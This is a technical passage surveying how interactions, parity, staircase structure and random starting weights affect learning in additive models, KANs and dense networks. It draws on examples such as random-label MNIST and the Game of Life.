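The formula follows from a rough calculation. Suppose we divide the input space into cells of side h and fit a simple polynomial in each. The polynomial differs from the function by about h^p, so its squared error is about h^(2p). Each cell contains about n·h^d examples, so noise in the data adds a squared error of about 1/(n·h^d). Smaller cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2p+d)), and the squared error is then n^(−2p/(2p+d)).

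With p = 2, d = 10 and n = 10,000, the best h is about 0.52. Each cell spans about half the range of every input and still contains only about 14 examples. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.07.

An additive target is much easier to learn. Stone (1985) proved in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* that additive spline fits achieve the one-input rate, n^(−2p/(2p+1)), for any number of inputs. In the same example, the best intervals are 0.16 wide and contain about 1,600 examples each, and the error is about 0.0006. A method that assumes only smoothness would need about 160 billion examples to reach that error.

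Models with interactions fall in between. Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial Splines and their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling*, showed that d in the exponent can be replaced by the largest number of inputs in any one term:

| Inputs per term | Error at n = 10,000 | Increase in n that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 0.0006 | 2.4 times |
| 2 (pairs) | 0.002 | 2.8 times |
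| 3 | 0.005 | 3.4 times |
| 10 (unrestricted) | 0.07 | 11.3 times |

These figures describe only the error from limited data. If the target is not additive, an additive fit approaches the closest additive function at the fast rate, but the variance of the omitted interactions remains as error however much data there is. An additive model can still be the better choice on a small dataset. In the example, it would have the lower error if the omitted interactions contributed less than about 0.07. The constants could change that threshold considerably, since an additive model with ten inputs has ten curves to estimate.

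### Targets made of simple steps

Many functions of ten inputs are neither additive nor arbitrary, and their errors can fall between 0.0006 and 0.07. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2017) studies targets computed in several steps, each of which combines only a few inputs or earlier results. A step that combines t quantities and has p derivatives contributes an error of n^(−2p/(2p+t)), and the slowest step determines the overall rate. Steps with less than one derivative also make the steps before them count as less smooth. A target that combines ten inputs two at a time, with p = 2 throughout, therefore has the same rate as an additive model with pairwise terms, although its output can depend on all ten inputs jointly.

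An additive function fits this scheme. Each of its curves has one input, and the final sum has d inputs but does not worsen the rate because it is infinitely smooth. A deep network can therefore learn an additive target at nearly the additive rate, even if additivity is not built into the network.

Some flexible methods do not adapt in this way. Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, which add up fixed, localised wave-shaped functions. When the target is h(x₁ + … + x₁₀) and h has a bounded slope, the wavelet error falls no faster than n^(−1/6), while the network error falls at the rate n^(−2/3). At n = 10,000, these rates are about 0.2 and 0.002.

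The network result applies to sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, although *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Kohler and Langer that gives similar rates for fully connected ones. The bound also contains a factor of log³ n, which is about 780 at n = 10,000, so the theorem cannot predict actual errors at that sample size. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artifact of the proof.

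Most importantly, training must bring the error on the training data close to the lowest that any network of the given size could achieve. If a large gap remains, the theorem shows that the error on new data is about as large as that gap. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open whether gradient descent meets this condition.

### Why parity gives almost no gradient

Gradient descent does not meet the condition for parity. If we code each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set S of bits is their product. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out that identifying S requires only a number of examples proportional to the total number of bits, because S is the solution to a system of linear equations. A network with |S| + 1 ReLU units can represent the parity exactly, because the parity depends only on the sum of the bits in S.

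A toy model shows what goes wrong. Suppose that ten bits matter and that the model's output is the product of the ten factors 1 − cᵢ + cᵢxᵢ. Each cᵢ runs from 0, where the model ignores the bit, to 1, where it uses the bit fully. For random bits, the average product of the output and the true parity is c₁c₂…c₁₀. The benefit of increasing c₁ slightly is therefore proportional to the product of the other nine:

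| Value of every c | Gradient for c₁ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 |

The gradient becomes useful only when the model is already close to the answer.

In a dense network, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on how strongly the parity of the bits in S correlates with whether the unit is on or off. Shoshani and Shamir proved that for random weights and no bias, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4), which is less than 10⁻¹⁰ when S has 100 bits. They write the squared correlation as an average over two random inputs, x and y, and average over the weights first. The probability that the unit is on for both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so it can be written as a power series in the inner product x·y. Terms of degree below |S| contribute nothing, because they cannot involve every bit in S, and parity averages to zero against anything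 that omits one of its bits. The remaining terms have an exponentially small total.

Some weights do give a strong signal, such as equal weights on the bits in S and zero on the rest. Random starting weights are almost never close to this pattern, and with such small gradients, training changes the weights almost at random. Shoshani and Shamir proved that the number of steps needed for meaningful progress grows exponentially with |S|.

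Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian starting weights, random noise in every step and a simplified loss. It applies to every sufficiently large parity, including the parity of all the bits. Earlier results, which go back to Michael Kearns in 1998, showed only that each algorithm in a broad class must fail on some parity. The assumption about starting weights is essential. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities efficiently from a specially designed starting network that does not depend on the target parity.

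A function can be hard to learn even without bad local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) examines a tree-shaped model that computes the parity of n bits by applying XOR at every node. No bad local minima prevent this model from learning parity. But from a state where the model has learned half of the parity, all downhill paths have order at least n/2, so the gradient and other lower-order derivatives do not reveal them. With 20 bits, a step of 0.1 along such a path might reduce the loss by about 10⁻¹⁰.

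### Lower-order terms as steps

A function with a high-order term can be far easier to learn if it also contains lower-order terms. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 bits. One was the parity x₁x₂…x₁₀, and the other was a "staircase" function, which adds lower-order terms to that parity.

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

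The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the parity, even though the parity is the staircase's last term. During training, the network learned the staircase's terms in order. The term x₁ gives a strong gradient from the start. Once the network has a feature for x₁, it can get x₁x₂ by adding only one bit, and each later term builds on the previous one in the same way.

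Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how large the steps are. Arrange the terms of a function so that each one introduces as few new bits as possible. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term introduces. They conjecture that a leap of L takes about d^(L−1) training steps, and at least about d, where d is the total number of bits and each step uses a new example. All four functions below have interaction order 4:

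| Target | Leap | Approximate steps for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 100 |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The last row follows from the size of the gradient. For a parity of k bits, the gradient at the start of training is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant bit and d^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. With k = 4 and d = 100, these are 0.001 and 0.00001. An average over n random examples has an error of about 1/√n, so detecting a gradient of 0.001 takes about a million examples.

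The loss may hardly change during this time. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) summarises a 2022 study by Barak and colleagues, which found that standard networks can learn parities of a few bits after a long plateau. The difference between relevant and irrelevant bits grows gradually during the plateau without affecting the loss, and then accuracy rises suddenly. Targets with several leaps produce several plateaus. The 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues shows this for a function of 100 bits whose terms involve 1, 5, 9 and 14 of them.

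The conjecture excludes a few exceptional combinations of coefficients, and the 2023 paper proves it only for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) proves that a leap of 1 is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a very wide two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to d. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) finds that two-layer networks can learn a wider class of staircases when training uses each example more than once.

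A staircase helps only if the model can learn new features. Methods that only train a weighted sum of fixed features need on the order of d⁴ (100 million when d = 100) features or examples for any of the four functions in the table.

Deeper networks can learn functions whose terms grow in larger steps. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies functions built in levels, where the terms at each level are twice as large as those at the level before. With 16 bits, such a function contains eight products of two bits, four products of four, two products of eight and the parity of all 16. A network with one more layer than the function has levels can learn it efficiently if trained one layer at a time, because each layer only has to multiply pairs of earlier features. Networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activations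 and moderate weights cannot even approximate such functions once the number of bits is large enough.

Whether a target has lower-order terms also depends on the input distribution. Parity has none when the input bits are fair and independent, but it can have strong single-input effects when the bits are biased, as in the earlier XOR example. Paren cites a 2020 result by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities from some non-uniform inputs. Single-input effects, which are all that an additive model captures, can therefore also help a dense network find interactions.

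### Trading width for examples

Representing a parity of k known bits takes a number of hidden units proportional to k, however many irrelevant bits there are. Finding the bits can take many more. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, calculate how many, using a measure they call effective width. This is roughly the number of different functions that the hidden units compute, so near-copies of a unit do not count. For D bits in total, they find that

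number of examples × effective width ≈ D^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on k. With D = 100 and k = 4, the product is about a million, so an effective width of 100 would require about 10,000 examples.

Their construction explains the tradeoff. Suppose each hidden unit adds up a pool of s bits. A unit's gradient reveals a relevant bit if the unit's pool contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. The signal has size about s^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about s^(k−1) examples. Covering all the possible combinations takes about (D/s)^(k−1) units. Smaller pools therefore require fewer examples but more units, and the product of the two stays at about D^(k−1).

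Below this limit, the gradients for different parities are all indistinguishable from zero, so a learner that updates its weights only when it detects a gradient never begins to learn. The calculation assumes an idealised learner, new examples at every step and non-negative starting weights. More width can also be a disadvantage, because once the effective width exceeds the number of examples, a network may be able to fit them by adjusting only its output weights, before it has found the relevant bits.

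Paren ran experiments on harder parities, in which half of the bits matter. Dense networks improved steadily with more examples. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, sometimes did worse with more examples when the number of training steps was fixed. Their accuracy was also low on the training data, so the extra examples had slowed training. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the dense networks and used different training settings, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference is due to architecture.

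### Rapid variation in a single input

Cancellation also makes rapidly oscillating functions hard to learn, even with one input. Suppose a ReLU unit is on for all x above some point b, and the network's remaining error is sin(2πKx). The gradient for the unit's output weight averages this error over the region where the unit is on. The positive and negative half-waves nearly cancel, and the remainder shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. Dense networks therefore tend to learn slow variation before fast variation, which is called spectral bias. The effect is much milder than for parity, where the signal shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

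Wang and colleagues found that KANs have less of this bias. Each spline coefficient acts only locally, so errors elsewhere cannot cancel its training signal. Refining the grid during training makes fast variation even easier to learn, but a grid that is too fine causes overfitting, as Liu and colleagues found.

Neural additive models have the opposite problem, because their subnetworks tend to smooth over real jumps. A jump requires a very large weight. This is why Agarwal and colleagues introduced the units with weight e^w that fitted most of the jumps in their test with random probabilities. These exp-centred (ExU) units compute

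f(e^w · (x − b)).

Agarwal and colleagues start w at around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of about 20 to 55, and f is a ReLU capped at, for example, 1. The output then rises from 0 to 1 over an interval 0.02 to 0.05 wide and is constant elsewhere. This width roughly suits that test, where neighbouring points are 0.02 apart. With standard starting weights, ExU units had trouble learning jagged curves too, so they work partly because the network's output is already jagged before training.

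ExU units helped little on real data. Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, where risk jumps at certain values of bilirubin and of a measure of lung function. ExU units produced jumpier curves than standard units, but both versions ranked patients by risk equally well, with an AUC of about 0.829 (1 would be a perfect ranking). ExU units also need strong regularisation to avoid fitting noise.

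### Varying the number of coupled inputs

Ni and colleagues tested directly how interactions affect the comparison between KANs and dense networks. Their targets are sums of R ridge functions,

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ φ(vᵣ·(2x − 1) + bᵣ),

shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each weight vector vᵣ has exactly s nonzero entries, so s is the number of inputs that each component couples. With s = 1 the target is additive, and with s = d every component mixes all the inputs. The curve φ is a square, a sine, a hyperbolic tangent or a SiLU.

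d and R each took the values 4, 16 and 64, and s ranged from 1 to d. Ni and colleagues trained cubic-spline KANs and dense networks with four activations, in about 175,000 runs. For each target and each limit on the number of parameters, from 250 to 100,000, they compared the best KAN with the best dense network.

KANs had a clear advantage for all four curves when s = 1, but it shrank sharply when s was above 1. For the square with 16 inputs, dense networks were generally better at the smallest parameter budgets, while KANs were better on every target at the largest. The crossover point depended on φ and on the available activations. When Ni and colleagues excluded the sine activation from the comparison on sine targets, KANs did better on 20 of 24 targets with 4 or 16 inputs at a budget of 10,000 parameters, but the gap between s = 1 and larger s remained.

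A KAN can represent all these targets, with straight lines in the first layer and copies of φ in the second. But each connection in these KANs has at least seven trainable numbers, even when it only needs to represent a straight line. With 16 inputs and 16 components, the KAN's first layer has at least 1,792 parameters, compared with 256 weights in a dense network. This is probably one reason dense networks do better at small budgets. An ordinary additive model can also represent the s = 1 targets, so that result is not specific to deep KANs. Ni and colleagues did not include an additive model in the comparison.

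In a further experiment, a dense network failed to learn a function it could represent. The network had 64 sine units, enough to exactly represent a sine target with 64 inputs and 64 components. With the correct weights set by hand, its mean squared error was 2 × 10⁻¹³. After training from random weights on the s = 1 target, the error was 0.54, not far below the 1.0 of a constant prediction. When Ni and colleagues supplied only the directions vᵣ and let training find the rest, the error fell to 0.000009. Giving the random weights the correct overall size did not help. The network had not discovered which inputs belonged in each component, even though each component had only one.

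### Fitting random labels

Ni and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. In one version, they kept the correct labels and measured accuracy on new images. In the other, they gave each training image a random digit label and measured accuracy on the training images. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can exceed about 10% accuracy only by memorising individual images.

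| Labels | Network | Up to 5,000 parameters | Up to 20,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Dense | 87.5% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Correct | KAN | 54.8% | 89.6% | 96.0% | 97.3% |
| Random | Dense | 11.7% | 18.2% | 47.6% | 100.0% |
| Random | KAN | 12.3% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 19.4% |

The last column exaggerates the difference because the largest KAN had just under 200,000 parameters, while the dense networks could use the full 500,000. The comparison at 100,000 parameters is fairer, and there the dense networks still memorised 47.6%, against 16.9% for the KANs. These KANs also had a coarse grid of three intervals and no SiLU term, so other KANs might do better.

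Poor memorisation can be an advantage, because a model that cannot fit noise is less likely to overfit. Stone's rates show how much a well-chosen restriction can reduce the data needed. But a restriction helps only if it excludes noise and keeps the real pattern. There is no sign that it helped on this task, since the KANs were less accurate than the dense networks on the correct labels at every budget. The ability to memorise did not prevent the dense networks from generalising either. The same family of networks reached 100% accuracy on random labels and 98.6% on new images with correct labels.

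The cause of the poor fit also matters. If KANs cannot represent arbitrary labellings of the images, they have a built-in preference for simpler functions. If they can but training fails to find the solution, training could also fail on intricate real patterns. With nearly 200,000 coefficients for 60,000 labels, a shortage of parameters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ni and colleagues tested whether suitable coefficients exist for the sine targets, but not for the image labels. A dataset in which only some of the labels are wrong would better test whether the restriction is useful, because a model would have to learn the real pattern and ignore the errors.

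## How much the result depends on the random starting weights

Ni and colleagues' network of sine units could represent its target exactly, but training from random weights ended at a poor solution. Different starting weights might have led to a different one. Initialisation sensitivity is how much a trained model varies when only its random starting weights change.

Runs with different random starting weights can differ in whether training succeeds, how accurate the trained model is, and the shape of its parts. Two equally accurate models may have different curves for the age of a house or, in dense networks, different interactions. An error score does not reveal differences in shape, but they matter to anyone who draws conclusions from the curves.

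Researchers usually measure sensitivity to the starting weights by repeating training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. A seed normally fixes both the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so differences between runs reflect both.

### Why spline additive models have a single solution

Some additive models have no such sensitivity. Suppose each curve is a weighted sum of fixed bumps, like the splines in a KAN, and put all the bump heights in one list θ. The predictions are then Bθ, where the table B gives the value of every bump at every data point. With a squared loss, fitting means minimising

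‖y − Bθ‖² + θᵀPθ.

The first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty for wiggliness. P contains the amount of smoothing, which the analyst has fixed in advance. Both terms are quadratic in θ and never negative, so the loss has the shape of a bowl. *A conic optimization framework for shape-constrained functional regression analysis* (2026) describes the version with one input as an unconstrained convex quadratic problem. For several inputs, *On leveraging constrained smooth additive regression models for global optimization* (2025) gives the solution as a formula:

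θ̂ = (BᵀB + P)⁻¹Bᵀy.

No starting point appears in it. Two analysts who use the same data, bumps and smoothing get the same curves.

The formula requires BᵀB + P to be invertible. The convention that each curve averages zero removes the most obvious case where it isn't. When inputs are strongly correlated, the matrix can be nearly non-invertible, which is one form of concurvity. Small changes in the data then change the curves a lot, but refitting the same data still gives the same curves.

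Yes-or-no outcomes have no such formula, so the usual method is to solve a series of weighted least-squares problems, as *Automatic knot selection in smooth additive models* (2026) explains. With a logistic link, the problem is still convex, so the starting point does not affect the final answer. Choosing the smoothing is a separate search over one parameter per curve, and this search may not be convex.

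A loss is convex if, for any two settings of the parameters, the loss halfway between them is no higher than the average of their two losses. The loss of a dense network is not convex in its weights. For example, two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 compute |x| = max{0, x} + max{0, −x}. Swapping the units gives weights −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 everywhere. If the target is |x|, the loss is therefore higher at the halfway point than at either of the two settings, which both fit the target perfectly.

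Networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, so it doesn't matter which of them training reaches. But a non-convex loss can also have points where gradient descent stops while the loss is still high, and the starting weights affect where it stops.

A NAM's loss is not convex either, because each of its subnetworks could compute |x| in this way. An additive form is therefore not enough to guarantee a single solution. The spline model has a single solution because its bumps are fixed and training only sets their heights. Fitting a spline KAN with one layer is also a convex problem, but adding hidden nodes allows more than one solution because those nodes can swap places.

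### How much a NAM's curves vary

Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, trained 100 NAMs on California house prices with the same settings and different seeds. The standard deviation of the curves between runs, averaged over the eight inputs, was 0.99. This is larger than the NAMs' typical prediction error of 0.57, which had a standard deviation of only 0.005 over ten runs. The curves diverged mainly in ranges with few houses, where they hardly affect the average error, so the runs had nearly the same accuracy despite their different curves.

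Radenovic and colleagues proposed a more stable design, the neural basis model. A single network computes 100 functions of one variable, h₁ to h₁₀₀, and every input's curve is a weighted sum of them:

fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ aᵢₖhₖ(xᵢ).

The average standard deviation of its curves was 0.20. Radenovic and colleagues attribute the NAMs' instability partly to too many parameters, but the basis model had more parameters on this dataset, about 65,000 compared with 54,000. Their other explanation fits better. The data for all the inputs help train the shared functions, and each input has only 100 weights of its own.

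Agarwal and colleagues deal with the variation by training an ensemble of 2 to 100 NAMs and averaging them. Averaging is most needed with their ExU units, whose jagged curves vary more between runs. They draw each member's curve as a thin, semi-transparent line and the average as a thick one, so a reader can see where the runs differ.

This method suits additive models because the average of M additive models is also additive:

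(1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ fᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾(xᵢ) = Σᵢ {(1/M) Σₘ fᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾(xᵢ)}.

The average curves describe the whole ensemble exactly. With a logistic link, this is true only if the ensemble averages the log-odds rather than the probabilities. The average of several dense networks is a larger dense network, which is no easier to interpret.

If runs vary independently, averaging M of them divides the standard deviation by √M. An ensemble of 100 NAMs would then reduce the standard deviation from 0.99 to about 0.1, and about 25 NAMs would be as stable as one neural basis model. Accuracy can improve much less. When Agarwal and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, the ensemble raised the AUC from about 0.829 to 0.830.

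The spread of the lines captures only part of the uncertainty about a curve, because all members learn from the same data. If the few very old houses in a dataset happen to be cheap, every member may learn the same misleading dip.

### The Game of Life as a test

With NAMs, the seed mostly affects the curves, but in other cases it determines whether training succeeds at all. The best-studied example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell is alive on the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it has exactly two and is alive now. Researchers can write down small networks that compute this rule, so they can tell whether a network failed because of its training or because it could not represent the rule.

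Let N be the number of live neighbours, from 0 to 8, and let C be 1 if the cell is alive now and 0 if it is dead:

| | N = 0 or 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0 | dead | dead | alive | dead |
| C = 1 | dead | alive | alive | dead |

The three live entries have 2N + C equal to 5, 6 and 7. Every other combination gives 4 or less, or 8 or more, so one weighted sum and one bump-shaped function are enough to separate the live entries from the rest. For example, 2 − (2N + C − 6)² is positive for 5, 6 and 7 and negative for all other whole numbers. Since N is a sum of eight cells, this is a single ridge function of nine cells, which a KAN of shape [9, 1, 1] can represent.

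Whether an additive model can represent the rule depends on its inputs. It can if the inputs are N and C and the model applies a threshold at zero. For example, the curve for N can be −0.5 at N = 2, 0.5 at N = 3 and −2 elsewhere, and the curve for C can be 0 for a dead cell and 1 for a live one. The sum is then positive exactly when the cell will be alive. The threshold is necessary because the four entries for N = 2 and N = 3 form an OR table, whose mixed difference is not zero.

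If the inputs are the nine separate cells, an additive model cannot represent the rule even with a threshold. Suppose a dead cell has two live neighbours, and we vary two of its other neighbours while the rest stay dead. The cell comes alive if exactly one of the two is alive (N = 3), and stays dead if neither is (N = 2) or both are (N = 4). This is XOR, which no additive classifier can represent. A model that receives the raw cells therefore has to combine them before it applies a bump.

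### Why small ReLU networks rarely learned the rule

Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, found weights by hand for a very small ReLU network:

- u₁ = max{0, N + 0.1C − 3}
- u₂ = max{0, N + C − 2}
- v = max{0, u₂ − 10u₁}

The result v is 1 if the cell will be alive and 0 otherwise. A final logistic unit pushes the output towards 0 or 1. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same weights to the 3 × 3 patch around every cell. It has only 25 adjustable numbers.

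Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of this design from random weights, each on a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. They counted a run as successful only if the network predicted every cell correctly. Three of the 64 succeeded. More than half succeeded when the networks were three times as wide. No minimal network learned to predict the board two steps ahead, and the networks had to be four times as wide for more than half to succeed. For three or more steps, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough.

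Springer and Kenyon interpreted these results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. It holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that happen to start with good weights, and that training succeeds because of them. A wider network contains more subnetworks, so it is more likely to include one with good starting weights. A Life network of three times the minimal width has six units in its first layer and three in its second, so it contains 15 × 3 = 45 subnetworks of the minimal design. If each independently had a 3 in 64 chance of starting with good weights, about 88% of such networks would contain at least one that did. The true figure is probably lower, because the subnetworks share units. The observed success rate is compatible with this explanation but does not prove it, since extra units may also help gradient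 descent recover from a poor start.

Small changes to starting weights that had led to success could make training fail. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a network that had learned the rule, flipped the sign of one randomly chosen weight, and trained again. About 20% of the 128 repeats failed. With four to six flips, more than half failed. Adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every weight made 36% fail. When they instead flipped one sign in the trained weights, about 90% of networks failed to relearn the rule.

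The choice of training boards also made a large difference. In the main experiment, the proportion of live cells varied from board to board. When it was fixed at 0.35 instead, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, about twice as many as at 0.4 and three times as many as at 0.3. Springer and Kenyon suspect that the best proportion is about 0.38, which leaves the most cells alive after one step. Such boards contain many cells with two or three live neighbours, the cases where the rule is hardest to get right.

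### Changing the activation function

Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, kept the minimal design and changed the activation function. They trained 16 networks with each of ten functions, on boards where half the cells were alive. These are the results for the eight functions without trainable parameters:

| Activation | Successful runs out of 16 |
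|---|---|
| Square, x² | 15 |
| SiLU | 15 |
| Absolute value | 8 |
| Leaky ReLU | 4 |
| CELU (a ReLU with a curved negative side) | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0 |
| Tanh | 0 |
| ReLU | 0 |

The ReLU result is consistent with the earlier three successes in 64 runs. At that success rate, there is a 46% chance that all 16 runs fail.

The other two functions have trainable parameters. One is a quadratic with three learned coefficients for each hidden unit, and Ahmed and Davis call networks that use it PolyKANs. The other is the parametric ReLU (PReLU), which multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. They trained 128 networks for each of three versions of both:

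| What training adjusts | Learned quadratic | Parametric ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 128 of 128 | 124 of 128 |
| Everything except the weights after the first layer | 128 of 128 | 128 of 128 |
| Everything except the activation functions | 78% | 59% |

The smallest networks that always succeeded had 23 trainable numbers, two fewer than the ReLU design. A network therefore does not need to be large to learn the rule if its activation function is suitable. Ahmed and Davis contrast this with the view that learning is a search for lucky subnetworks, in which success depends on scale.

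The improvement is not specific to KANs. A PolyKAN is close to an ordinary network with adjustable activations, because it has one learned function for each hidden unit, whereas a standard KAN has one for each connection. The parametric ReLU resembles a KAN even less and did just as well. The activation also does not need to match the bump in the rule, as a quadratic does, since a parametric ReLU is only two straight lines joined at zero.

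Ahmed and Davis suggest that smooth functions may be easier to train, but smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, because the parametric ReLU has a corner and succeeded, while sigmoid and tanh are smooth and failed. Blocked gradients may explain the failures with ReLU. In the minimal network, the whole signal passes through the single unit v. If the input to v is negative on every board, v is always zero, and a small change in any earlier weight leaves it at zero, so the gradient for those weights is zero. The network can then only predict the same value for every cell, and some of Springer and Kenyon's failed networks did predict that all cells would be dead. The leaky and parametric ReLUs have a nonzero slope on the negative side, which lets the gradient through. Their higher success rates fit this explanation, but neither team tested it directly.

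The learned quadratics were also less sensitive to the proportion of live cells in the training boards. All 16 runs succeeded at most proportions between 0.05 and 0.9. The lowest success rate was 12 of 16, at 0.9, where the parametric ReLU succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. Every design failed at 0.95. At that proportion, a cell has only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of being alive on the next step, so most batches of eight boards contain no live cells to predict.

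In the perturbation tests, flipping the signs of trained weights made some PolyKANs fail to relearn the rule, but flipping more signs did not clearly make failure more common. Random noise had a marked effect only at sizes of 0.75 and above. Networks with SiLU were the most sensitive to flipped signs, even though they had succeeded in 15 of 16 runs from fresh random weights, so a high success rate does not guarantee that a solution is robust.

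The ranking of activation functions also depends on the training method. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) trained similar minimal networks without the final logistic unit. They trained 100 networks of each design at each of seven learning rates. With the Adam optimiser and random boards, 89% of networks with tanh in the first layer succeeded, compared with 24% of ReLU networks. The best learning rate for tanh was 0.03, thirty times the rate Ahmed and Davis used for all their networks. The designs differ in other ways too, so the learning rate may not account for the whole gap, but tanh's 0 out of 16 does not mean that tanh networks cannot learn the rule.

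Bibin and Dereventsov also replaced the random boards with one hand-designed board containing the most informative patterns, each in four mirrored positions. With plain gradient descent and momentum, the success rate of tanh networks rose from 60% to 95%, and that of ReLU networks from 15% to 29%. Better data can therefore reduce much of what looks like bad luck with starting weights, without changing the network.

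Trying several seeds is a practical solution for Life, because some random starts work and others don't. It hardly helps with a large parity, where nearly all starts are equally bad.

### Starting weights for KANs

In Liu and colleagues' original design, the spline coefficients of a KAN start as random numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.1, whatever the size of the network. *Initialization Schemes for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Rigas, Alexandridis and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) compares this baseline with rules that take the size into account.

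Two of the rules come from dense networks. The LeCun-style rule chooses the weights so that the values leaving a layer have the same variance as those entering it. Otherwise the signal could grow or shrink with every layer. The Glorot-style rule also tries to keep the gradients stable as they pass backwards through the network. The third rule is a power law without a theoretical derivation. For a layer with n inputs, G grid intervals and splines of degree k, it sets the standard deviations to

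- (n(G + k + 1))^(−α) for the weights of the SiLU terms
- (n(G + k + 1))^(−β) for the spline coefficients.

Rigas and colleagues trained 126,240 KANs on five functions of two variables, with 96 combinations of depth, width and grid size. For each combination they took the median over three or five seeds and checked whether a rule beat the baseline on both training loss and error:

| Rule | Share of combinations where it beat the baseline |
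|---|---|
| LeCun-style | 0–8% |
| LeCun-style with rescaled splines | 1–17% |
| Glorot-style | 60–78% |
| Power law, α = 0.25 and β = 1 | 88–98% |
| Power law, best of 81 pairs of α and β | 95–100% |

The ranges cover the five functions. The last row favors the power law because it uses the best pair of exponents for each combination. The row with fixed exponents is a fairer comparison, although Rigas and colleagues chose that pair after seeing the results. On three differential equations, the same pair beat the baseline in 83%, 55% and 60% of cases.

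The rule matters more in larger networks. Rigas and colleagues also fitted 20 physics equations with a small KAN, which had two hidden layers of 8 nodes and 5 grid intervals, and a large one, which had three layers of 32 nodes and 20 intervals. For the force on a charge moving through electric and magnetic fields, the median relative errors were:

| Rule | Small KAN | Large KAN |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0037 | 0.38 |
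| Glorot-style | 0.0038 | 0.0015 |
| Power law, α = 0.25 and β = 1.75 | 0.0011 | 0.00017 |

The larger network was about a hundred times worse than the small one with the baseline, but better than the small one with the other rules. Someone who tested only the baseline might have concluded that large KANs are unsuitable for this equation.

In a layer with 32 inputs, 20 intervals and cubic splines, the successful power-law initialization in this table gives standard deviations of 0.19 for the SiLU weights and about 0.000009 for the spline coefficients. The network therefore starts almost as a dense network with SiLU activations, and the splines take shape during training. With the baseline initialization, the splines start as random wiggles. Because each coefficient affects its spline only locally, wiggles between training points may remain after training. This would explain why the large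 baseline network had a low training loss despite its large error.

Rigas and colleagues also examined the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small training step changes the predictions at all the data points. Each of its eigenvalues determines how quickly training removes one pattern of error. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, so a pattern whose eigenvalue is a million times smaller takes about a million times as many steps to remove. With the baseline, a few eigenvalues were very large, the rest fell off steeply, and the gap widened during training. With the power law, the eigenvalues remained stable.

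These experiments compare rules for drawing the weights, and the medians don't show most of the variation between draws from the same rule. Sohail (2024), in *On Training of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, also varied the rule but not the draw. Sohail trained KANs and dense networks on five datasets with 27 combinations of three starting rules, three optimisers and three learning rates. The choice of combination affected the final accuracy of the KANs more than that of the dense networks. But all three starting rules came from work on dense networks, which may have put the KANs at a disadvantage.

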